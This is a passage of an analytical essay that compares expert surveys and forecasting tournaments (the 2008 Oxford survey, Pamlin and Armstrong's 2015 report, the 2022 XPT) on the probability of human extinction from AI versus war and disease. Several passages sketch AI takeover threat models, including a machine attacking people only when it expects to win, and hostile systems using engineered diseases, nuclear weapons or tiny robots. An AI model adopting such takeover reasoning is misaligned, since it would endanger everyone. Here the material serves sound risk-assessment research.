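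Numerical estimates also reveal disagreements that words can hide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a group of AI experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Experts at both ends could have called extinction "unlikely".

Another defence is that people can improve a bad number later. Rowe and Beard (2018) describe this view in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, but warn that a mistaken or overconfident number may be worse than none, particularly if it only reflects existing biases. The defence is also stronger when the reasoning behind a number is published. If Dar's calculation is wrong, another physicist can find the faulty step, but critics of the 5% cannot show where it went wrong because Sandberg and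 Bostrom published no reasoning for it.

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard distinguish between predicting a disaster, setting priorities and getting different groups to work together. An insurer needs an accurate probability. Someone setting priorities may need only to rank the risks correctly, and groups trying to agree that a problem deserves attention may need only a rough upper or lower limit. The 5% estimate for AI is best suited to the last use, because it is some evidence that a varied group did not regard the danger as negligible.

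Toby Ord set a similar limit on his own later estimates, which ÓhÉigeartaigh describes as meant to show the right order of magnitude. If that allows an error of about a factor of three in either direction, an estimate of 5% could mean anything from roughly 1.6% to 16%. The medians for war and engineered pandemics fall within that range, but the median for natural pandemics is far below it.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, called the survey's estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable", partly because nobody had calibrated the respondents. They still used the survey, alongside two other approaches, because it directly measured what they wanted to know, the probability of extinction.

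### What a larger Delphi study adds

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate method than a one-off guess. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks from AI, conducted between September and November 2025. The study compares AI risks with one another over five years, so it cannot show whether AI is more dangerous than war or disease.

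Saeri and colleagues required each expert to have at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. Participants gave probabilities only for risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 experts for each risk. Saeri and colleagues note that experts selected this way may be especially worried about the subject they chose to study, and that the participants had no proven record as forecasters. Some had also volunteered, so self-selection remained a problem.

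After each of the first two rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons people had given, and could revise their own answers. Of the original 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, and the comments revealed that some experts were thinking about harm to the systems and others about harm to humans. The researchers therefore left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to read the low scores as a judgment of the subject's importance. The Oxford respondents may have disagreed just as much about what "killed by superintelligent AI" meant, but no one could tell from the survey.

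For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, a much lower threshold than extinction. The experts gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies continued as they were and one in which they also took practical and cost-effective steps against AI risks. For "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% in the first scenario to 12% in the second.

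That difference matters for the Oxford survey, whose published labels do not specify what respondents should assume about future precautions. Two respondents who disagreed only about whether governments would act could give answers that differed by a factor of nearly two, which is much larger than the gap between AI and war in the Oxford ranking.

Even in this much larger study, the order of the leading risks was uncertain. The top five had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of catastrophe ran from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. The order also depended on the question. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th by severity.

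The experts still disagreed after three rounds about how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, including AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

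## Other expert rankings and estimates before 2015

AI also ranked high in two other comparisons from this period, the list of extinction scenarios in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks and Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Pamlin and Armstrong held workshops on the report in January 2014. Both comparisons have close ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, which ran the Oxford survey. Other researchers asked people about AI alone, so their results can show how dangerous those people thought AI was, but not whether they thought war or disease more dangerous.

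### Bostrom's order of extinction scenarios

Bostrom listed eleven ways intelligent life on Earth might end suddenly. He wrote that he had tried to rank them roughly by probability, but meant the order as "a basis for further discussion" and made no firm claims for it.

| Place | Scenario | Bostrom's comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Hard to regulate, since it needs no rare isotopes or large factories |
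| 2 | Nuclear war | Large arsenals remain, and civilisation might collapse even if some people survived |
| 3 | Someone shuts down the computer simulation we live in | Follows from an argument that we may be simulated minds |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity |
| 5 | Genetically engineered organism | Researchers had already made a deadly mousepox virus by accident |
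| 6 | Nanotechnology accident | Careful engineering could prevent it |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Nobody should be confident of having thought of everything |
| 8 | Physics disaster | Seems impossible on current theories, which may be incomplete |
| 9 | Natural disease | Travel and city life help diseases to spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet | A real but very small risk |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Bostrom hoped that technology could counteract it in time |

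Superintelligence ranks fourth, or third if the simulation scenario is excluded. Six of the scenarios match rows on the 2008 survey form, and the Oxford medians put those six in almost the same order. The main differences are that, in the Oxford medians, nuclear war ranks below both superintelligence and engineered pandemics, and superintelligence is tied with nanotechnology weapons.

Bostrom gave little reason for ranking nuclear war as high as second. He argued that it counts as an existential risk because nobody could be sure a full-scale war would leave survivors. That is a reason to include it in the list, but the same could be said of several scenarios he ranked lower.

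The similarity between the two rankings is weak evidence that either is right. Bostrom directed the institute that ran the 2008 survey, and three people he thanked for comments on his paper, Cirkovic, Hanson and Treder, later took part in the Oxford conference. Bostrom had also presented an earlier version of the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promoted molecular nanotechnology, so his audience probably needed little persuading that nanotechnology belonged at the top.

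AI's place also depends on what the list was meant to cover. Bostrom ranked the scenarios by how likely they were to end "Earth-originating intelligent life", and he set no deadline. A strict reading of that phrase would leave AI off the list, because a machine that killed everyone and carried on would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. Bostrom evidently meant to include such a machine.

Bostrom might have ranked AI higher than fourth in a single list of all existential catastrophes. He had separate lists for disasters that some form of advanced civilisation survives, and machine minds are prominent in them. First among his "shrieks" was a takeover by an upload, a human mind copied into a computer, where it could go on to improve itself. A superintelligence with faulty goals came second. Third was a repressive world government, which a small group might set up if it controlled the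 first superintelligence. Bostrom thought the shrieks had substantial probability.

Bostrom also described "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually loses the things people value. In the first, uploads and artificial minds that can copy themselves almost instantly compete, and those that spend nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits crowd out the rest. He never merged his lists, so AI has no overall rank in them.

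He suspected that fiction distorts such judgements. Many films show heroes fighting off monsters or robot warriors, but hardly any show humanity dying out suddenly, because that would be dull to watch. If people find familiar stories more realistic, they will overestimate the chance of the first kind of disaster and underestimate the chance of the second. Correcting for this could raise or lower the risk assigned to AI, because a long war against robots makes a good film but the quick end that Yudkowsky described at Oxford does not.

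### Kruel's questions to AI researchers

No speaker at the Oxford conference came from an AI laboratory or a computer science department. Three years later Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began asking people in those fields about AI risk. In the email reproduced in LessWrong's *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, he told them that he wanted to learn how academics saw artificial general intelligence (a machine with broad abilities like a person's) and its possible risks. According to an archived copy titled *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, he added that he was not a journalist and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog".

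The list of interviews on LessWrong has more than 30 names. They include the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Most of the others also worked in AI or computer science, but Kruel included a few outsiders, such as the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The list leaves out people who ignored the email, and those with strong views in either direction may have been more willing to answer a stranger's questions.

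According to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, most respondents apparently found it implausible that human-level AI would lead to human extinction. This is the clearest sign from the period that AI researchers may have worried less than the people surveyed at Oxford. However, people may use "implausible" for probabilities as different as 5%, the Oxford median, and one in a million.

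Kruel's wording also makes the numbers people gave hard to compare. According to AI Impacts, he asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Suppose a respondent thought there was a 10% chance that someone would build AI badly, and a 30% chance that everyone would die if that happened. They would answer 3% if they thought the question covered both events, but 30% if they assumed the AI was badly done.

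The respondents' doubts do not seem to have come from a belief that capable machines were far away. Kruel asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Twenty people answered in full, and their medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070, all well before the Oxford survey's deadline of 2100. Still, these 20 may not be typical of those who thought extinction implausible.

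Pamlin and Armstrong suggested that people who develop AI could be motivated to play down the threat from their own creation. The Oxford respondents, who had chosen to attend a meeting about catastrophes, are open to the opposite criticism. AI researchers and people who studied catastrophic risks also had little contact with each other. In 2013 a mainstream AI conference in Beijing invited Sandberg to join a panel on what would happen if AI research succeeded, and Pamlin and Armstrong counted the invitation among the main events of that year.

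### Surveys at conferences on machine intelligence

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and again surveyed the participants. Sandberg and Bostrom's report, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), includes the questionnaire, the respondents' fields and the quartiles for several questions, which their 2008 report had left out. They received 35 forms and estimated the response rate at about 41%.

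The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought such a machine would never exist.

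The 2008 survey did not estimate whether anyone would build human-level machine intelligence by 2100. Someone who accepted all three of these median dates might put the chance at about 70%. If they also accepted the Oxford figure of 5% for extinction, and thought that superintelligence would follow quickly, the chance of extinction given that human-level machine intelligence was built would be about 7% (5 divided by 70). No one is known to have given both answers, so this is only a rough way to combine the two surveys.

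For the question about consequences, respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". They put more weight on the two extremes than on the middle. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that many individuals gave high probabilities to both extremes, so the group had not split into optimists and pessimists. Their text gives no percentage for catastrophe. Such a percentage would not be directly comparable to the 2008 figure anyway, because the question assumed that someone would create the machine, had no deadline, and covered more than extinction.

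Respondents who gave a later date for a 10% chance of human-level machines were more likely to expect neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8. This was one of three correlations that remained significant after Sandberg and Bostrom corrected for the large number they had tested.

The respondents included eight people in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six philosophers. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between fields in how good or bad people expected the outcome to be. This suggests that a person's field mattered little among people who chose to attend such meetings, which is relevant to the complaint that most of those at Oxford in 2008 did not work on AI. But with groups of six or eight, the survey could have detected only a very large difference. On a five-point scale of how much they had thought about the subject, respondents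 averaged 3.75, close to the level for a minor research interest.

Respondents also estimated the chance that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy* that February, a question that was settled within weeks. Their answers ranged from 30% to 90%, with a median of 64.5%, and Watson won. One respondent wrongly believed that the match had already taken place. A single question is far too little to measure anyone's skill at forecasting.

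Sandberg and Bostrom also summarised a survey by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would have the abilities of a third-grade pupil by 2030, pass the Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to pass for human) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Estimates of the risk to humanity varied so widely, with no consensus, that a median would not represent the group well. The survey did not compare AI with other dangers.

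A 2007 online poll by Bruce Klein, whose respondents were mostly AI optimists, had put the median date for machines surpassing human intelligence between 2030 and 2050. In *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), a blog post signed Anders3, Sandberg suggested that these surveys roughly agree because the people who tend to answer them "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". If so, the agreement does little to confirm the estimates, since asking more such people mostly measures the same opinion again. He added that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

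### The Global Challenges Foundation's twelve risks

Unlike the conference surveys, the foundation's report compared AI with other dangers. Pamlin and Armstrong began with the academic literature and kept dangers that met two conditions: someone had estimated that the impact might be "infinite", and people could reduce the probability or the damage. The second condition excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts. They then checked their list against the priorities of leading organisations. Finally, they took it to two workshops, one with risk experts at the Future of Humanity Institute and one with financial experts at the London office of the reinsurer Munich Re. Participants removed nothing and added one danger, the collapse of the global economic and political system.

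Pamlin and Armstrong defined an infinite impact as the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. This is broader than extinction. They gave a second probability, for reaching the "infinite threshold", a level of damage that could set off a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. For pandemics, they described this level as two billion or more deaths. The estimates cover 100 years, or 200 for climate change. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

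| Danger | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact | Chance that the first leads to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 100% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1.3% |
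| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1.5% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | No estimate | n/a |
| Global system collapse | No estimate | No estimate | n/a |
| Bad global governance | No estimate | No estimate | n/a |

AI has no fixed place in this table because its range starts at zero, so it could rank last as well as first. But for infinite impact, AI ranks first if its probability is above 0.1%, as it is in all but the lowest hundredth of the range. At 5%, the middle of the range, AI would be 50 times as likely as unknown consequences and 500 times as likely as nanotechnology to have an infinite impact. At the lower threshold, 5% would only tie it with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and unknown consequences.

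#### Why both figures for AI are the same

AI's lead therefore depends on the assumption that an AI disaster big enough to reach the threshold would also leave no survivors. Pamlin and Armstrong reasoned that a machine would attack people only if it expected to win, and that one able to bring down civilisation could certainly kill the survivors. Yudkowsky described a similar scenario to the Oxford conference.

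The argument is strongest for a single machine of extreme intelligence. Pamlin and Armstrong also considered a future in which extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Many AI systems of differing ability would then exist, and the dangers would include economic disruption and wars fought with AI. Such a war could kill two billion people and leave billions alive, so if it counts as an AI disaster, AI should be more likely to reach the threshold than to have an infinite impact. If the chance of going from the threshold to an infinite impact were 2%, as it is for unknown consequences, a 5% chance of reaching the threshold would mean only a 0.1% chance of an infinite impact, and AI would tie for first place.

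#### Where the figures came from

Pamlin and Armstrong collected existing estimates from different literatures and called the results placeholders. They said the figures ranged from rigorous calculations for asteroids to "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI, the risk they described as least known. For the AI range, their notes cite only the 2008 Oxford survey and a 2013 blog post by Kruel, including its comments. They warned that only a small group of people had estimated the probability, many of them with "a passion for AI".

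The mixture of sources largely explains AI's lead. Pamlin and Armstrong's figures for an infinite impact from nuclear war and from synthetic biology are about 200 times lower than the Oxford medians for extinction by nuclear war and engineered pandemics. For nanotechnology and natural pandemics, they are about 500 times lower. An infinite impact includes more than extinction, so consistent figures would have been higher. Only AI kept its Oxford median, as the middle of its range. For other dangers, Pamlin and Armstrong could draw on a wider literature, such as models of nuclear winter and records of past pandemics. If equally sceptical sources had existed for AI, its figure might have fallen too, though nobody knows by how much.

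The figures for unknown consequences, second in the table, have an even weaker basis. Their only source in the notes is again the Oxford survey, whose published results include no estimate for unknown dangers.

The Oxford survey had one advantage over Pamlin and Armstrong's comparison, because all the estimates it ranked were guesses. Pamlin and Armstrong's comparison has a guess at the top and a calculation based on craters further down. To show such differences, they rated each danger on three scales: how well people understand the steps that lead to disaster, how much data exists, and what kind of estimate is available. They thought some of the figures might change by orders of magnitude as science progressed.

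The report also has other ties to the Oxford group. Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve dangers, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom had made the collaboration possible. Baum helped with the method. Pamlin and Armstrong thanked 23 other people for their input, including workshop participants. Seven of them, including Sandberg and Ord, had posts at the institute. But the list also includes an actuary, climate specialists and the publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so the workshops could draw on views from outside the institute.

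Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that many experts saw synthetic biology, rather than AI, as the most serious future risk. Pamlin and Armstrong's own figures for synthetic biology were far below the middle of their range for AI.

| Source | Whose judgement | What it compared | Where AI came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | One philosopher | Eleven ways for intelligent life to end suddenly | Fourth |
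| AGI-09 survey, 2009 | People at a conference on artificial general intelligence | AI alone | No ranking; opinions on risk varied very widely |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | AI alone | No ranking; much weight on both very good and very bad outcomes |
| Kruel's interviews, from 2011 | More than 30 people, mostly in AI and computer science | AI alone, in the questions on extinction and timing | No ranking; most found extinction through AI implausible |
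| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Two authors, using published estimates | Twelve dangers, nine of them with a figure for infinite impact | First for infinite impact if its probability is above 0.1%; the range of 0–10% also allows last place |

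## The 2008 ranking compared with the 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasters in the XPT, like respondents to the Oxford survey, ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction before 2100, but they gave it a lower probability. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts), compared with 5% in the Oxford survey.

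Dissatisfaction with earlier estimates helped prompt the 2022 tournament, which the economist Ezra Karger ran with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that when he looked for existing figures, he found policy reports, individual authors' guesses and a survey at a conference where people had "really quickly written down their forecasts". He did not name the conference, but the description fits the 2008 Oxford conference.

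### How the tournament worked

The organisers spent about six months defining their questions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered everything from annoyance to extinction. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. All participants had to estimate the chance of these outcomes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

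The forecasting had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions online and revised their answers.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team saw what other teams had concluded, and its members could change their forecasts a last time.

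Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage and produced more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside to reward accuracy. It used a proper scoring rule, which makes honesty the best policy. One common rule of this kind charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p* then expects a penalty of

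q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

A small payment in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger and his colleagues had tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. One third were rewarded for matching the real outcome, one third for matching superforecasters' forecasts, and one third received no reward for accuracy. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both beat the unrewarded group. It is unknown whether the method also improves forecasts for 2100.

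According to Karger, XPT participants stated their own beliefs about 2100 without any reward for accuracy, and separately made rewarded predictions about other people's beliefs. Hadshar's forum post on the AI results describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is less precise. The published results mainly use the unrewarded beliefs. Like the Oxford answers, the XPT's 3% and 0.38% were given without a reward for accuracy.

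Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute left questions about extinction by disease out of the main tournament because it feared that discussing them might spread dangerous information. It instead asked them in one-off surveys before and after the tournament, without debate or written reasons. The headline figures come from the later survey, which only seven biorisk experts completed, down from fourteen in the first.

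### Who took part

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post swaps the two group sizes, but it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which would have been impossible if only 80 had taken part.

The superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or by performing best in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. Their record is mostly on questions about politics and economics whose answers were known within a year or two. The institute looked for experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk. About 500 people applied, and the institute's assistants judged their expertise. The chosen group included about 30 AI experts, 14 biorisk experts (eight of them graduate students), roughly ten nuclear experts and 15 people who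 studied existential risk in general.

Karger called this a convenience sample and acknowledged that it leaned towards effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, in which concern about AI is common. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the full results quoted in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

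The same discussion gives drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Some participants said the work wore them down. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting so long for comments that their memory of the reasoning had faded. That participant's teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Karger read the debates as they happened and thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand.

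### The two surveys side by side

The Oxford survey and the XPT asked similar questions, but the differences affect how far their answers can be compared.

| | Oxford survey, 2008 | XPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Conference participants, perhaps only 13 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts |
| Wording on AI | People killed by "superintelligent AI", with no definition | Extinction that AI causes, with detailed definitions |
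| Lower threshold | At least one billion deaths | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years |
| Extinction | Death of all humans | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
| Time until 2100 | About 92 years | About 78 years |
| War | All wars, with a separate row for nuclear wars | Nuclear weapons |
| Nanotechnology | Separate rows for weapons and accidents | Not a main category |

The Oxford survey's threshold of one billion deaths was about 15% of the world's population in 2008. The XPT's lower threshold was 10% of the population, or about 800 million people in 2022, but the deaths had to occur within five years. In the Oxford survey, deaths from several nuclear wars decades apart could add up to a billion.

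The shorter period explains very little of the difference. If the yearly risk were constant, a 5% chance over 92 years would be equivalent to about 4.3% over 78 years, which is still far above 0.38%.

The next table gives the medians for 2100. In the last column, the AI figure comes from AI experts, the nuclear figure from nuclear experts, and the figure for any cause from all the experts.

| Danger | Oxford, a billion deaths | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Oxford, extinction | Superforecasters, extinction | Specialists, extinction |
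|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 2.13% | 5% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pandemics | 10% | 0.8% | 2% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pandemics | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and other natural dangers except disease | Not asked | 0.05% | Not asked | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | Not asked | 9.05% | 19% | 1% | 6% |

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Biorisk experts estimated a 3% chance of one caused by engineered pathogens and a 0.85% chance of one caused by natural pathogens. The experts as a whole put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20%.

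#### The order of the dangers

AI has the highest median for extinction in the 2008 Oxford survey and among both the superforecasters and the specialists in the 2022 tournament. The specialists also ranked the four dangers common to both surveys in the same order as the Oxford respondents: AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural pandemics. But a different group of specialists estimated each danger, so the order may partly reflect how cautious each profession is with numbers. The superforecasters' ranking is a better comparison because the same people judged every danger, as at Oxford. They put nuclear war second and engineered pandemics third.

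The people who studied existential risk in general are probably the closest match for the Oxford participants, many of whom also came to compare dangers. According to Williams, they ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear war, so they disagreed with Oxford about second place. Williams says every other group also ranked biological risk below both, but this conflicts with the specialists' median estimates for extinction, which were 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. Those medians come from seven biorisk experts and about ten nuclear experts, so either could easily have been different.

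AI's lead over nuclear war hardly changed between 2008 and 2022. The median for AI was 5 times the median for nuclear war at Oxford, 5.1 times among the superforecasters and 5.5 times among the specialists. The close match may be partly luck, but it is notable because the groups disagreed so much about the size of both risks. AI's lead over engineered pandemics varied much more. The median for AI was 2.5 times the median for engineered pandemics at Oxford and 3 times among the specialists, but 38 times among the superforecasters.

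At the lower threshold, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and AI second. Their median for nuclear war was about twice their median for AI, as was the Oxford respondents' median for a billion deaths. The Oxford respondents gave an even higher figure for all wars combined, a category the XPT did not include.

AI ranked first alone in 2022 partly because the list of dangers had changed. In the 2008 Oxford survey, it tied for first with nanotechnology weapons, and wars of all kinds were only one percentage point behind. Neither was a main category in the XPT. Nanotechnology did come up in the debates as part of the risk from AI, when some teams suggested that an AI system might use tiny robots to kill people.

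#### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In the Oxford survey, the median for AI causing extinction was the same as the median for AI causing a billion deaths, a ratio of 100%. In the XPT, the median for extinction was about 18% of the median for catastrophe among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. The difference is large, though these are again ratios of medians.

Most of the fall in the AI extinction figure, from 5% in the Oxford survey to 0.38% among the superforecasters, comes from a lower ratio of extinction to catastrophe. The superforecasters' ratio is 5.6 times lower, while their probability of catastrophe is about 2.3 times lower, at 2.13% compared with Oxford's 5%. Multiplied together, these differences account for the whole thirteenfold fall. Nuclear war shows almost the same pattern, with a probability of catastrophe 2.5 times lower and a ratio 5.4 times lower.

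The XPT teams' written arguments contain a possible reason. According to Hadshar's summary, forecasters who argued against extinction by AI said that the logistics would be difficult and that millions of people live in very remote places. They argued that a machine would gain little by hunting those people down and that people would defend themselves. Yudkowsky had said at Oxford that nobody could hide. Forecasters on the other side pointed to engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that a hostile system might have to succeed only once.

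#### The date matters

The superforecasters did not put AI first at every date.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. Their estimate for AI was three times the nuclear one for 2050 and five times for 2100, although Hadshar describes both as roughly ten times. More than nine tenths of the AI risk they estimated by 2100 came after 2050. The Oxford survey asked about only one deadline, so nobody can tell whether its respondents also expected most of the danger from AI to come late.

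### Why the figures are lower

The XPT provides the best evidence that the choice of respondents matters. Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in the same months, with the same definitions and a chance to read each other's arguments, yet the experts' median was eight times as high. The gap between the AI experts (3%) and the Oxford respondents (5%) is much smaller, at less than a factor of two.

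In the XPT's opening stage, before any discussion, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI was 6%, slightly higher than Oxford's. This is the XPT figure most like the result of a one-off survey. The superforecasters began at 0.5%. Estimates may therefore not have fallen generally since 2008, and the difference may come from adding the superforecasters, who thought the risk much lower. The comparison is imperfect, since most of the Oxford speakers did not specialise in AI.

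Persuasion could explain why the AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%. Karger also suggested that the experts had noticed growing attention to AI safety that year. Some participants dropped out, which makes the change harder to interpret, although Karger doubted that they would have changed their minds much. The superforecasters' estimate moved only from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the groups roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

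Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had changed the other's views much. They suggested that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be tested. In support, they found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

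#### Selection

The experts' links with effective altruism could have raised their estimates, just as an interest in catastrophe could have raised those at Oxford. But Karger thought that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them, which would have lowered the group's estimates. Three superforecasters told him that they would not take part because they did not believe the risks were serious. If many others felt the same, a more typical group of superforecasters would have had an even lower median.

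Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This supports the idea that a meeting full of worried people would raise all the estimates more than it would change their ranking. Karger thought some people might see the world as more fragile than others do. He also pointed out that the dangers may be connected, since advances in AI could make biological weapons easier to develop.

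Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about AI than about asteroids and other natural dangers, for which their medians were almost identical, at about 0.004%. A general tendency to worry therefore does not fully explain their disagreement. Past events give some guide to how often natural disasters happen, but no such record exists for AI.

#### Rewards and small numbers

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. Hadshar reports that the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that fifth included only five experts.

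The superforecasters' high scores at reciprocal scoring are weak evidence that they were right about 2100, though they could mean that good judges see less danger. A person whose own view is close to the group's can easily guess the group's view, whether or not the group is right. The superforecasters won because they were better at predicting one another, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Many superforecasters already knew each other and had discussed forecasts for years.

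XPT participants could also give very small probabilities, such as the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by AI before 2030. Some of the Oxford respondents must have done the same, since their median for extinction by nuclear terrorism was 0.03%. The way a question is asked can still matter a great deal. Someone who feels that extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like a small number. Members of the public gave far lower figures when the institute asked for odds and supplied examples of rare events. Karger said that researchers know very little about how to get good estimates of rare events.

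#### When advanced AI might arrive

Another possible explanation is that superforecasters expected advanced AI later, with a median date of 2060 compared with 2046 for the AI experts. Both dates are decades before 2100.

Hadshar uses a survey taken after the tournament to try to separate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive from how dangerous it would be. The survey asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, in the form of cheap systems that could fully replace human labour or would transform the economy as deeply. The superforecasters who answered then gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the same people had given 0.225% for extinction by AI without that assumption. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%.

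The new question, as quoted in the post, was about human extinction and did not specify a cause. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI risk, but some or all of that apparent rise may come from counting other causes. In the main tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, and experts had put it at 6%. The answers also do not show how much of the disagreement was about timing.

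The groups disagreed about what advanced AI would do. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. According to Karger, the less worried participants had more faith in regulation and in researchers' ability to make AI systems share human values.

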